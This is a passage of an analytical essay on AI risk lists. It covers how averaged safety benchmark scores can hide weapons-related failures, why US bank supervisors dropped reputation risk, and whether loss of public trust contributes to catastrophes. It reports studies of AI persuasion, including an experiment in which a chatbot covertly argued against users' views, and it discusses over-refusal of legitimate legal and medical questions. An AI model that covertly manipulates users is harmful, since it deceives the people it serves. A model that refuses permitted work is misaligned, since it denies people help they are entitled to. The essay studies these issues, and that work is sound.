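If a list directs testing, tests should change when entries are added or removed. OpenAI removed persuasion and nuclear weapons from its tracked list in April 2025, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has no category for either. The card has seven headings for evaluations in the categories that OpenAI still tracks. Two of the seven headings cover self-improvement, which gained its own entry in the 2025 revision.

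The tests match the list closely, partly because a card's preparedness chapter exists to report on whatever the policy tracks. Evidence from outside that chapter is more informative. Harmful manipulation returned to one of OpenAI's lists in May 2026 without risk tiers, and four months later it appeared in none of the headings in the first nine chapters of the Astra card. Loss of control also lacked firm tiers, but tests closely related to it took up 51 pages.

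A threshold therefore does not seem necessary for heavy testing. OpenAI had its own strong reasons to test alignment in September 2026, weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it had said it preferred to monitor manipulation after release. Similarly, Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but by the time of Claude Mythos 5.1 the company was reporting results from at least four cyber evaluations. Anthropic had revised the policy in between, so this comparison is only suggestive.

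Models' behaviour can also appear to follow a change in a list when it has another cause. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a specific category for military uses from its usage policy. Zeng and colleagues found that the two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they tested refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category, a lower rate than earlier versions. OpenAI was apparently making the model less cautious about many things at once. One of the two versions dates from November 2023, before the new policy, and the overall refusal rate across the policy's categories fell from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest.

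### How an average can hide weapons

Buyers and journalists often want a single safety score. Producing one requires combining results for different harms, which raises the same problem as combining scores in a company risk register.

Suppose a test has ten categories with 100 prompts each. Nine cover minor harms, such as insults, and the tenth covers weapons. A developer trains a new version of its model that gives more polite answers but is easier to persuade to help with weapons.

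| | Safe answers, nine minor categories | Safe answers, weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 99% | 90.9% |
| New version | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

The average rises by 2.6 points even though dangerous answers about weapons increase from 1 to 20, because the new version gives 45 fewer bad answers in the minor categories. The new version is safer overall only if a bad answer about weapons is less than about 2.4 times as harmful as an insult (45 ÷ 19). Anyone who ranks the two versions by their average implicitly accepts that trade-off, though few people would if asked directly.

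AILuminate's overall grade works much this way. The safety benchmark is still version 1.0 and has 12 categories, including defamation and "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. Each category has 1,000 prompts in the official test, so a false statement that damages a living person's reputation counts as much as help with nerve gas. AILuminate's categories form a mixed list by the definition used here.

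The grade depends on the share of all replies that break the rules, mostly in comparison with a reference system built from two of the best-scoring small open-weight models. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 240 replies, or 2% of the total. A model that breaks them in 110 replies would earn "Very Good", because that is less than half as many. All 110 could be about weapons, in which case the model would have helped with 11% of the weapons prompts. Even the top grade, "Excellent", requires only that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules, so a model could earn it with 11 bad replies about weapons.

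MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, so a careful reader could spot such a model. But the headline grade can mislead, and MLCommons designed it partly for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy or release a system. The test also has limits that no weighting would fix, because it consists of single questions and answers and does not simulate an expert who keeps changing tactics until the model complies.

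That omission probably matters more for weapons than for embarrassing replies, because someone who wants a weapon has a reason to keep trying, while ordinary users can come across an insult by accident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, and that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. MLCommons' separate jailbreak benchmark is still a draft, at version 0.5. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the whole family of benchmarks covers 59,624 prompts and 109 models, with work on AI agents under way.

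AIR-Bench combines many more categories. Its 5,694 prompts cover 314 narrow categories, which form the 45 groups. Its main score is the share of risky requests that a model refuses. In the original test of 22 models, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest average refusal rate, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct had the lowest, at 15%. Despite Sonnet's high average, Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law.

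Whether that exception is dangerous is debatable. Many people want a chatbot to answer legal questions, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. But a refusal score counts an answer about tenancy law and an answer about explosives as equal failures, so a composite score can penalise useful behaviour as heavily as dangerous help.

Splitting a category can also change the composite score even if the model stays the same. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each narrow category, so a group split into 20 narrow categories would have roughly 360 prompts, and a group split into two would have about 36. Averaging over prompts would give the first group ten times the weight of the second. Averaging over the 45 groups avoids this but gives every group equal weight, whatever the severity of its harms. People in the budget experiments also drifted towards equal shares.

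Composite tests also become outdated. The latest release listed on Stanford's AIR-Bench leaderboard is version 1.5.0, from February 2025, which predates the EU Code of Practice. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes a set of 400 prompts that mixes misinformation, cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. It marks the set as saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to separate the best models. A model that refuses 98% of these prompts still complies with eight, and its average score does not show whether those eight produced fake news or instructions for a poison.

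Capability tests would make a combined score even harder to interpret, because a high score is reassuring on a refusal test but worrying on a virology test. OpenAI avoids this problem in its cards by judging each tracked category against its own threshold, so a good result on hallucination cannot offset a bad one on biology.

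## Why US bank supervisors removed reputation risk

For about thirty years, US bank examiners assessed a bank's reputation alongside risks that can make a bank collapse, such as bad loans and a shortage of cash. They stopped in 2025, and in April 2026 two of the three main federal supervisors banned the practice by rule. They did so partly because they said assessing reputation took effort away from more serious risks, which is also the main worry about AI risk lists that mix reputational and catastrophic harms. Companies rarely explain changes to their risk registers, but these agencies had to publish their reasons, evidence and answers to critics.

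### How reputation entered bank examinations

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began organising its examinations by type of risk in 1995. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC started with nine types: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, foreign exchange, transaction, compliance, strategic and reputation risk. It later stopped treating foreign exchange separately and renamed transaction risk "operational risk". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, also added reputation to its manuals in the 1990s.

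The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises banks, and its 1995 guidance listed reputation among six risks. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) repeats the definition from that guidance: the potential for bad publicity about a bank's practices, "whether true or not", to drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to expensive lawsuits. This definition covers only the bank's own losses, so if a bank cheats its customers, their losses matter only if the publicity then hurts the bank.

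The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk but expressly excludes strategic and reputational risk. Banks have to hold capital against operational risk, so they need figures for it, and lost goodwill does not leave an exact amount in their records the way a fine does.

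### What examiners may no longer do

The OCC and FDIC issued their rule on April 7, 2026, and it took effect on June 9. It defines reputation risk as any risk that a bank's conduct could harm the public's view of it for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to the bank's financial or operational condition. Examiners may not use this risk as grounds to criticise a bank, even informally, or to lower its rating, refuse it a licence or demand extra capital. They also may not press a bank to drop customers for their political or religious views, or solely for running a lawful but politically unpopular business. They may not use another power, such as supervision of money laundering controls, as a pretext. The rule binds only the agencies, so banks can still turn customers away to protect their own reputations.

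Public fear that a bank is running out of money falls outside the definition of reputation risk, so examiners can still act on it. The agencies added the word "operational" to the definition after reading public comments. They reasoned that customers may leave a bank if they expect a cyberattack or natural disaster to interrupt its services, which could threaten its solvency.

Under the rule, examiners can raise a public concern about a bank only if it has a clear and direct connection to the bank's finances. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a bulletin for banks, paraphrases the rule's definition of reputation risk as covering reasons "unrelated" to a bank's condition. That wording would also let examiners raise concerns that are only loosely connected to the bank's finances.

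The Federal Reserve has also taken reputation out of its examinations, a change it announced in June 2025. It proposed a binding rule in February 2026, but its *Regulatory Developments* still described that rule as a proposal in June 2026. Until the Federal Reserve adopts a final rule, the change rests on policy, which later leaders could reverse more easily than a rule. In June 2026, the three agencies also reissued 15 joint guidance documents without their references to reputation risk, according to Newsroom America.

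The Federal Reserve's proposal keeps the 1995 definition and makes no exception for a bank's financial condition. It relies instead on examiners' continuing power to address credit, liquidity and other risks directly.

### Whether reputation predicted bank failures

The agencies mainly argue that separate attention to reputation did not make banks safer. To test part of this claim, the OCC built statistical models of past bank failures. The models already included the supervisors' standard ratings, known as CAMELS, which cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Adding examiners' reputation ratings did not improve the forecasts, but adding some of their ratings for basic financial risks did. The OCC also looked at "matters requiring attention", its formal findings of problems that a bank must fix. Singling out the findings that mentioned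 reputation did not improve the forecasts either.

This is reasonable evidence that the separate rating was redundant, but weaker evidence that reputation carried no information. An examiner who saw a scandal as a sign of poor management may have lowered the management rating, in which case the CAMELS ratings already contained the warning. A successful warning would also look useless in this test, because a bank that fixed its problem would not fail. The OCC does not give the number of failures or the size of any effect, and it concedes that no such analysis could completely settle concerns about safety.

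The agencies also say they have never known reputation to be the main cause of a bank's unsafe condition. When reputation did play some part, they say, weak capital, bad assets or a lack of cash usually mattered more. They believe most damage to a bank's reputation affects its finances through risks that examiners already assess.

### Subjective judgements and diverted effort

The agencies admit they could not clearly explain how a bank should measure reputation risk or which customers created it. Examiners had to guess how the public would react to a business decision, and the agencies say these guesses sometimes reflected staff's personal views.

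As evidence, the OCC used software that scores text for subjectivity from 0 to 1. Formal findings averaged 0.43 if they mentioned reputation and 0.33 if they did not. For other supervisory records, the averages were 0.41 and 0.28. These scores measure the language examiners used, and writing about public opinion may need more words of judgement than writing about capital ratios. A better test would be to give several examiners the same file and see how often they agreed, but the OCC reports no such test.

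The argument about wasted effort bears most directly on AI risk lists. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made it in Bowman (2026), in *Statement on Reputation Risk Proposal*, where she complained that reputation had "diverted focus" from measurable financial risks. The OCC's figures show how often its formal findings listed reputation as a concern:

| Year | Main concern | Secondary concern |
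|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.65% | 2.14% |
| 2017 | 1.50% | 23.96% |
| 2020 | 1.88% | 19.91% |
| 2024 | 0.65% | 14.68% |
| 2025 | 0.00% | 2.19% |
| Whole period, 2016 to 2026 | 1.25% | 15.97% |

Reputation appeared in about one finding in six, but it was the main concern in only about one in 80. Most findings that listed it also listed other risks, so the OCC expects that the total number of findings may not fall. The figures don't show how many hours examiners or banks spent on reputation, and the agencies present it as their own judgement that this work diverted resources. The agencies also don't explain in the rule why the share of findings that listed reputation rose from under 3% in 2016 to over 25% in 2017. A change that sudden could as easily come from a new way of recording findings as from greater concern about reputation.

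The OCC says that removing reputation risk from supervision could bring substantial savings for the banks it supervises, while the FDIC thinks the total economic effect on its banks is unlikely to be substantial.

Comparing examinations before and after 2025 could show whether the freed effort went to more serious risks, but other changes will make the result harder to interpret. The OCC says its findings were already becoming less frequent for unrelated reasons. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC also finalised a wider rule that directs examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That rule sets a higher threshold for formal criticism of any kind and gives banks more responsibility for managing risk, according to *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026).

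### Pressure on lawful customers

The fourth reason is that officials could use reputation to cut off people or businesses they disliked. The agencies cite congressional staff reports on "Operation Choke Point", a Justice Department programme from the 2010s, and on banks' treatment of cryptocurrency firms. They also cite a 2025 study by Sachdeva and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which found that when regulators stressed reputation risk at a small number of banks, those banks may have reduced lending to firms that officials considered controversial, or stopped doing business with them. The firms then borrowed from other banks on similar terms.

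That study supports the claim that pressure changed banks' behaviour but suggests the damage was limited. The OCC replies that the firms still bore the cost of finding a new lender and could have suffered more if officials had pressed more banks. It also argues that banks may have lost profitable customers, which would have made them slightly less safe.

The issue is highly political. The agencies wrote their rule partly in response to President Trump's executive order of August 2025, which described reputation risk as a possible pretext for refusing service to people because of their beliefs. Thiruchelvam's *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (2026) describes the power to turn a customer away as a "political football". In October 2026 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that disadvantaged customers because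 of their views or lawful businesses. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* links these cases to the banks' reputation policies. Experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the OCC's findings and said the risk to banks' reputations was real.

Banks may have adopted such policies because examiners expected them to, or because they feared losing other customers. The rule removes only the pressure from examiners.

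### The bank runs of 2023 and other objections

Most comment letters supported the rule, but some opponents pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023 as proof that a damaged reputation can destroy a bank. That March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and First Republic failed in May.

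These banks failed when customers lost confidence in them. The agencies answer that customers had lost confidence in the banks' finances, which examiners can still assess under the carve-out. They say they found no sign that non-financial reputation contributed, and argue that the failures show why examiners should concentrate on financial risks.

This answer works for Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses were real. But it also depends on how the agencies define reputation risk. Their definition excludes every fear clearly tied to a bank's finances, which leaves the fears least likely to start a run. One commenter objected that reputation risk is always financially material, and the agencies replied only that their experience had shown otherwise.

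Economic theory makes the boundary harder to draw. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a run can ruin a healthy bank, because each depositor has a reason to withdraw if others seem likely to. A scandal unrelated to money could in principle start a run. Suppose a bank relies on deposits from one unpopular industry, and other customers leave because they dislike the association. Examiners could still criticise the bank for depending on deposits that might vanish, much as they can for concentrating its loans in one sector, but not for the association itself, even if they expected the association to trigger the withdrawals.

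Other opponents valued reputation risk as an early warning and feared that without it examiners would miss fraud, discrimination or scandals such as fake customer accounts. The agencies answer that those practices remain illegal and that examiners will still look for them, with more time to do so. Looking for illegal conduct does less to protect customers from harmful practices that no law yet forbids, for which an examiner might previously have cited reputation risk.

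Some commenters wanted clearer standards instead of a ban. The agencies said that nobody had offered a workable way to measure reputation risk, and that even a good measure would be a poor use of resources without a proven link to financial harm.

*The Risk of No Reputation (or, The Reputation Paradox)*, from Compliance Alliance's bank-compliance newsletter, criticizes the Federal Reserve's version on different grounds. It argues that if reputation risk merely duplicated other risks, removing it would be housekeeping and would hardly need a binding rule. But a risk category can add nothing to a forecast and still give officials a way to pressure banks. The agencies' case depends on both being true of reputation risk, and the evidence for each is separate.

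### Which arguments apply to AI risk lists

The case against a separate reputation entry applies fairly well to an AI developer's own image. If a chatbot defames someone or a model evades its safeguards, a list can name those failures directly, and adding the developer's embarrassment counts the same harm twice. The bank carve-out suggests a practical test, which is to ask what would worry the public and assess that. This works only if the list has other entries that cover those worries. Bank examiners could drop reputation because they already had ratings for credit and liquidity, but a short AI list may have no other entry that would lead anyone to notice the underlying cause of a scandal.

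The same reasoning does not justify removing trust erosion from an AI risk list. The OCC tested whether reputation ratings predicted bank failures. It did not try to measure what the public loses when confidence falls. If voters stop believing accurate election results, there will be no equivalent of a bank's liquidity rating to measure the damage. The agencies also treated public trust as important. They argued that taking sides in political disputes would harm their legitimacy, and judged this a greater danger than giving up supervision of reputation, although they had no measurement of either.

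The bank agencies' concern about subjective judgement may apply even more strongly to trust erosion than to a company's image. An official who scores "misinformation" must decide which disputed claims are false, and the White House cited free speech when it told NIST to drop the term. Clear definitions and published reasons for each score would leave less room for personal views, but the agencies found no definition precise enough for their purposes.

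Bank supervisors' preference for measurable risks with a record of causing failures is the hardest part of their reasoning to apply to AI. Banks have often failed because of bad loans and cash shortages, so supervisors can learn from past cases. AI-assisted biological attacks that kill thousands and a lasting loss of control over an AI system have no such record. A government that applied the banking standard to its AI risk list could delete the catastrophic entries along with the reputational ones.

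## When loss of trust contributes to a catastrophe

People who distrust their government may refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, which adds to the death toll. This kind of effect is the best argument for keeping trust erosion and catastrophic harm on one list, because separating them makes most sense if one has little effect on the other. The argument does not cover a developer's own reputation, which affects catastrophes mainly by influencing how the developer behaves.

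### How smaller harms could add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The "decisive" route is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms from AI weaken political, economic and social systems over the years, until a shock that those systems could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

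Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has weakened democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Distrust left over from years of disinformation turns into unrest and makes it much harder to restore order. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

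The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a contributor a risk factor. The EA Forum reference entry *existential risk factor*, which cites Ord's work, defines it as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A risk factor need not be able to cause a catastrophe by itself, and the same idea applies to smaller disasters.

Research on "epistemic security" describes how lost trust could act as a risk factor. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and judge reliable information, and argues that a democracy needs such information to coordinate its response to a crisis. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) adds that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, so a country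 could become more vulnerable even if its information got no worse.

The argument for a shared list then has four steps:

1. AI lowers public trust, or helps someone else to lower it.
2. People with less trust cooperate less in a crisis.
3. Less cooperation makes disasters likelier or more severe, by enough to matter.
4. Assessors who use separate lists overlook this effect.

The evidence is strongest for the link between trust and cooperation. It is much weaker for AI's effect on trust and for the last step, from a badly handled crisis to a catastrophe.

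### How far AI moved opinions in 2026

Two large sets of experiments from 2026 measured how much AI can change people's opinions. Changing an opinion is different from lowering trust, but someone who wanted to turn the public against a health agency could use the same ability.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters (including four world champions) and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

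AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only matched the best-prepared debaters. Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

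Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

People in these studies had agreed to discuss a set topic, which is rare in everyday chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to everyday use by recruiting 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

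Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The margin of error for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero on this measure. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

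One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But participants whose earlier chats predicted more openings received over twice as many covert arguments, and their views shifted no further, so a passing mention may not be very persuasive.

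Timing may also explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

These results make secret manipulation through a chatbot's instructions look less dangerous than many people feared. They don't rule out the danger, since Velez and colleagues tested one low-profile issue with a deliberately restrained chatbot, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. They provide less evidence about trust erosion. Participants in the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did, but neither team reports how its conversations affected trust in government, science or the news.

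AI could also lower trust without persuading anyone of a particular claim. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions during Sudan's conflict, argues that merely alleging a deepfake encourages a general scepticism that leads people to reject genuine material. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Trust during COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best available test of whether trust matters in a disaster, because it struck almost every country and killed millions of people, enough to pass even the million-death threshold in the expert survey of AI risks. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, after adjusting infection rates for factors such as income, altitude and season. Countries with more trust had fewer infections. If the link is causal,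 bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by these amounts:

| Kind of trust | Reduction in infections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

Both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccine coverage in rich countries with ready access to vaccines. By contrast, the standard indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infection rates. A government that judged its readiness by those indices alone could have overlooked trust, which was more informative.

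The figures in the table are probably a poor guide to what AI could do. Comparing countries cannot show that trust caused the difference, as Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested each kind of trust without adjusting for other social conditions. Low trust in other people was closely associated with inequality and corruption. A corrupt government may deserve distrust and also manage a pandemic badly, in which case restoring trust without ending the corruption would help much less than the figures suggest. Trust was not significantly associated with the share of infected people who died. The larger figure is also for trust between people, which is not what "lost trust" usually means in AI risk lists.

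Surveys of individuals partly support the claim that loss of trust contributes to catastrophes. *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) found that trust in government strongly predicted vaccine hesitancy across 113 countries. When the study separated different kinds of trust in seven countries, trust in health institutions and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies had the most robust effects. A single score for "public trust" could therefore miss a collapse of confidence in the one agency that people need to believe. Studies that follow the same people over time are scarcer but more convincing. The review *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* includes a study of 51,600 British adults in which a rise in trust in government was associated with greater compliance.

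Trust can also make an epidemic worse. The review *Covid-19* describes a comparison of countries in which infections peaked early where trust was either very low or very high. In the high-trust countries, this may be because people who trust each other mix more freely. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that German states with more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year but larger increases afterwards. This may be because states that protected frail people early had more of them still alive and at risk later.

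There is good reason to think trust in health authorities helps people cooperate, and weaker evidence that it saves lives. An assessor who entered the 40% figure in an AI risk list as the harm caused by deepfakes would badly overstate that harm.

### From a badly handled crisis to a catastrophe

Evidence that loss of trust contributes to catastrophes comes mostly from scenarios. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a September 2025 exercise in which the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security had 30 experts work through four imaginary crises. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes blaming a minority community then provoke retaliation. An assessor who considered only the chemical weapon would miss the retaliatory violence.

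Parts of these scenarios have already happened. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, although the bank was solvent. In 2024, false claims about the identity of an attacker in Southport, England, fuelled riots. Both events fell far short of mass death. AI is only one influence on how people respond to misinformation. According to Seger, managing AI risk was one of seven areas for government action that the experts named, and the others included local news and cybersecurity.

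Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also counts against her argument, because countries with little trust in their governments suffered badly and civilisation still recovered.

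Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that a complicated model is more realistic, and calls for simulations and for monitoring that would warn of critical thresholds. She leaves it to later work to establish where those thresholds are, so a manager cannot yet use her account to decide how much a given fall in trust matters. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain that gradual harm is hard to study because it leaves no single incident to inspect, it has many causes besides AI, and researchers must decide which outcome to follow and for how long. They argue that this uncertainty should lead to better studies instead of automatically lowering the priority of such harms.

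Kasirzadeh's case against separation rests on what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". If one group assesses social harms and another assesses catastrophes, each with its own methods, dangers that neither group covers can build up. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly warns that assessments often neglect second-order effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment. Chin classifies weapons as a first-order risk, with a direct path from misuse to deaths. An assessor who considered only that path could overlook whether people would follow official advice after an attack.

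This is a good reason to connect the two assessments, but connecting them does not require ranking trust and weapons equally or adding their scores. Kasirzadeh proposes different oversight for each route, with a network of bodies to monitor accumulating harm in each sector and central control of the most advanced AI development.

### Putting a number on an indirect effect

An assessor can count lost trust as a contributor to disaster by estimating how much it changes the disaster's probability:

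indirect cost per year = (new probability − old probability) × loss

Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and a fall in trust raises its yearly chance from 1.0% to 1.2%. The indirect cost of the fall in trust is the increase in expected loss, which is 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million a year. If lower trust also increased the damage by 10%, the expected yearly loss would rise from $1 billion to $1.32 billion, and the indirect cost would be $320 million a year. A fall in trust that affected several disasters would have an indirect cost for each.

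The 0.2 points are an assumption, and no study described here estimates the equivalent figure for AI. But a rough figure is more useful here than a 1-to-5 likelihood rating, which would probably be the same for 1.0% and 1.2%.

The effect of low trust on expected losses from catastrophes depends heavily on how long it lasts. Switzerland's risk analysis puts the expected loss from a pandemic at CHF 8.8 billion a year. If low trust would make a pandemic 5% more damaging, a full year of it would add about CHF 440 million to expected losses, but four weeks would add only about CHF 34 million, because a pandemic would be unlikely to strike in that time. The Swiss method already values several weeks of lost confidence with large demonstrations at CHF 870 million. On these assumptions, including the effect on pandemics would raise that figure by only about 4%. A permanent loss of trust would matter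 much more, because the public would be less willing to cooperate in every later disaster.

### When the same harm counts twice

If lost trust has its own entry, its indirect cost can easily appear on the list twice. Suppose the fall in trust also does $100 million of direct harm a year, perhaps because people give up useful services. Adding the $200 million indirect cost from the first version of the example brings the total to $300 million. One team enters that total under trust, while another team, assessing the disaster, notices that the public has become less cooperative and uses the 1.2% probability.

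| Method | Disaster entry | Trust entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect cost in both entries | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Indirect cost in the disaster entry only | $1.2 billion | $100 million | $1.3 billion |
| Indirect cost in the trust entry only | $1.0 billion | $300 million | $1.3 billion |

The correct total is $1.3 billion. Keeping the indirect cost in the disaster entry sizes the disaster correctly but makes trust look like a $100 million problem. Moving it to the trust entry shows what restoring trust would be worth but understates the disaster's current danger. Either method works if both teams know which one they are using. A project that fully restored trust would be worth $300 million a year under both, so its funding should not depend on where the list records the benefit.

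The same error can happen in reverse, when a disaster itself destroys trust and the list records that loss under both entries.

### Fear of scandal as an incentive for developers

A developer's reputation can affect the risk of catastrophe by changing what the developer does. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model this as a game. Developers choose whether to make a safe product at extra cost, and users choose whether to adopt it. Some users pay for careful journalism that identifies a developer as safe or unsafe correctly with probability q. If every user follows such journalism, the model's payoffs imply that safety is the more profitable choice when

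(2q − 1) × b > c

where b is what the developer gains from each adoption and c is the extra cost of making the product safe. With journalism that is right 90% of the time, safety pays if it costs less than 80% of the gain. At 60% accuracy it pays only below 20%, and if reports are no better than a coin toss it never pays. In the simulations, cooperation also broke down when careful journalism cost users too much.

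If the formula applies to real developers, fear of scandal probably does most to prevent failures that outsiders can see. Any user can publish a chatbot's insult, so q is high for insults. Few journalists can check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so q may be close to 0.5 for weapons uplift. Concern for reputation could therefore make chatbots more polite while doing little to prevent catastrophic harm.

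Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three examples of companies that changed course after bad publicity. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. Apple apologised and let users choose whether staff could review their voice recordings after the Guardian revealed that contractors had been listening to them. After a Vox investigation, OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped departing employees from disparaging the company. Publicity can clearly change companies' behaviour, but we can't tell from three selected cases how often it does, and none of them involved a catastrophic capability.

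The OpenAI case is also evidence of the opposite incentive. Terms that silence former employees protect a company's reputation by keeping their criticism from the public, including any about its safety work. OpenAI removed those terms under outside pressure only because a journalist found out about them.

Relying on the press has other weaknesses. In the simulations of *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when news outlets had too little incentive to investigate. When outlets investigated developers well, regulators in the model stopped investing properly in their own checks.

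The covert persuasion experiment shows how a company might be penalized for bad conduct without any press coverage. Participants in the covert group were more likely than the others to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The penalty was small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale for recommending it, and they did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the study. A company that saw such figures might abandon covert persuasion or make it harder to notice. Velez and colleagues used an AI model to remove some mentions of basic income that seemed forced, and a company could do the same to avoid complaints.

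Improving visible behaviour may also leave slower harms in place. Li and colleagues point out that an assistant can repeatedly validate a user's belief that other people cannot be trusted, even when each reply looks acceptable on its own. A developer that reviewed single replies for anything embarrassing would miss this pattern.

None of the sources described here documents an AI company concealing a safety incident to protect its reputation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though it made the company look bad. But a list of disclosed incidents cannot show how common concealment is, because it leaves out any incidents that companies successfully hid.

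## Ways to weight or separate unlike harms

There are at least five ways to set priorities between trust erosion and mass death, and which harm ranks higher can depend on the method. Suppose an AI risk list includes two threats to a government. One is a biological attack planned with a model's help, which has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The other is a wave of convincing fake recordings of ministers, which has a 60% chance of making the government lose public confidence for several weeks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the recordings lead to no deaths and that the attack does no damage apart from the deaths.

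| Design | Rule | What someone must supply | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Score each kind of damage, weight the scores and add them | Probabilities, scores and weights | Depends on the weights |
| Total in money | Price each kind of damage and add the amounts | Probabilities and prices | The crisis, at Swiss prices |
| Threshold rule | Put harms that could kill more than 1,000 people before all others | A threshold and rough death tolls | The disaster |
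| Separate lists | Rank each kind of harm within its own budget | A split of the total budget | Neither |
| Profile | Show each kind of damage without a total | An estimate of each kind of damage | The reader decides |

### A weighted sum

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, gives the usual formula:

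V = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + (w₃ × v₃) + …

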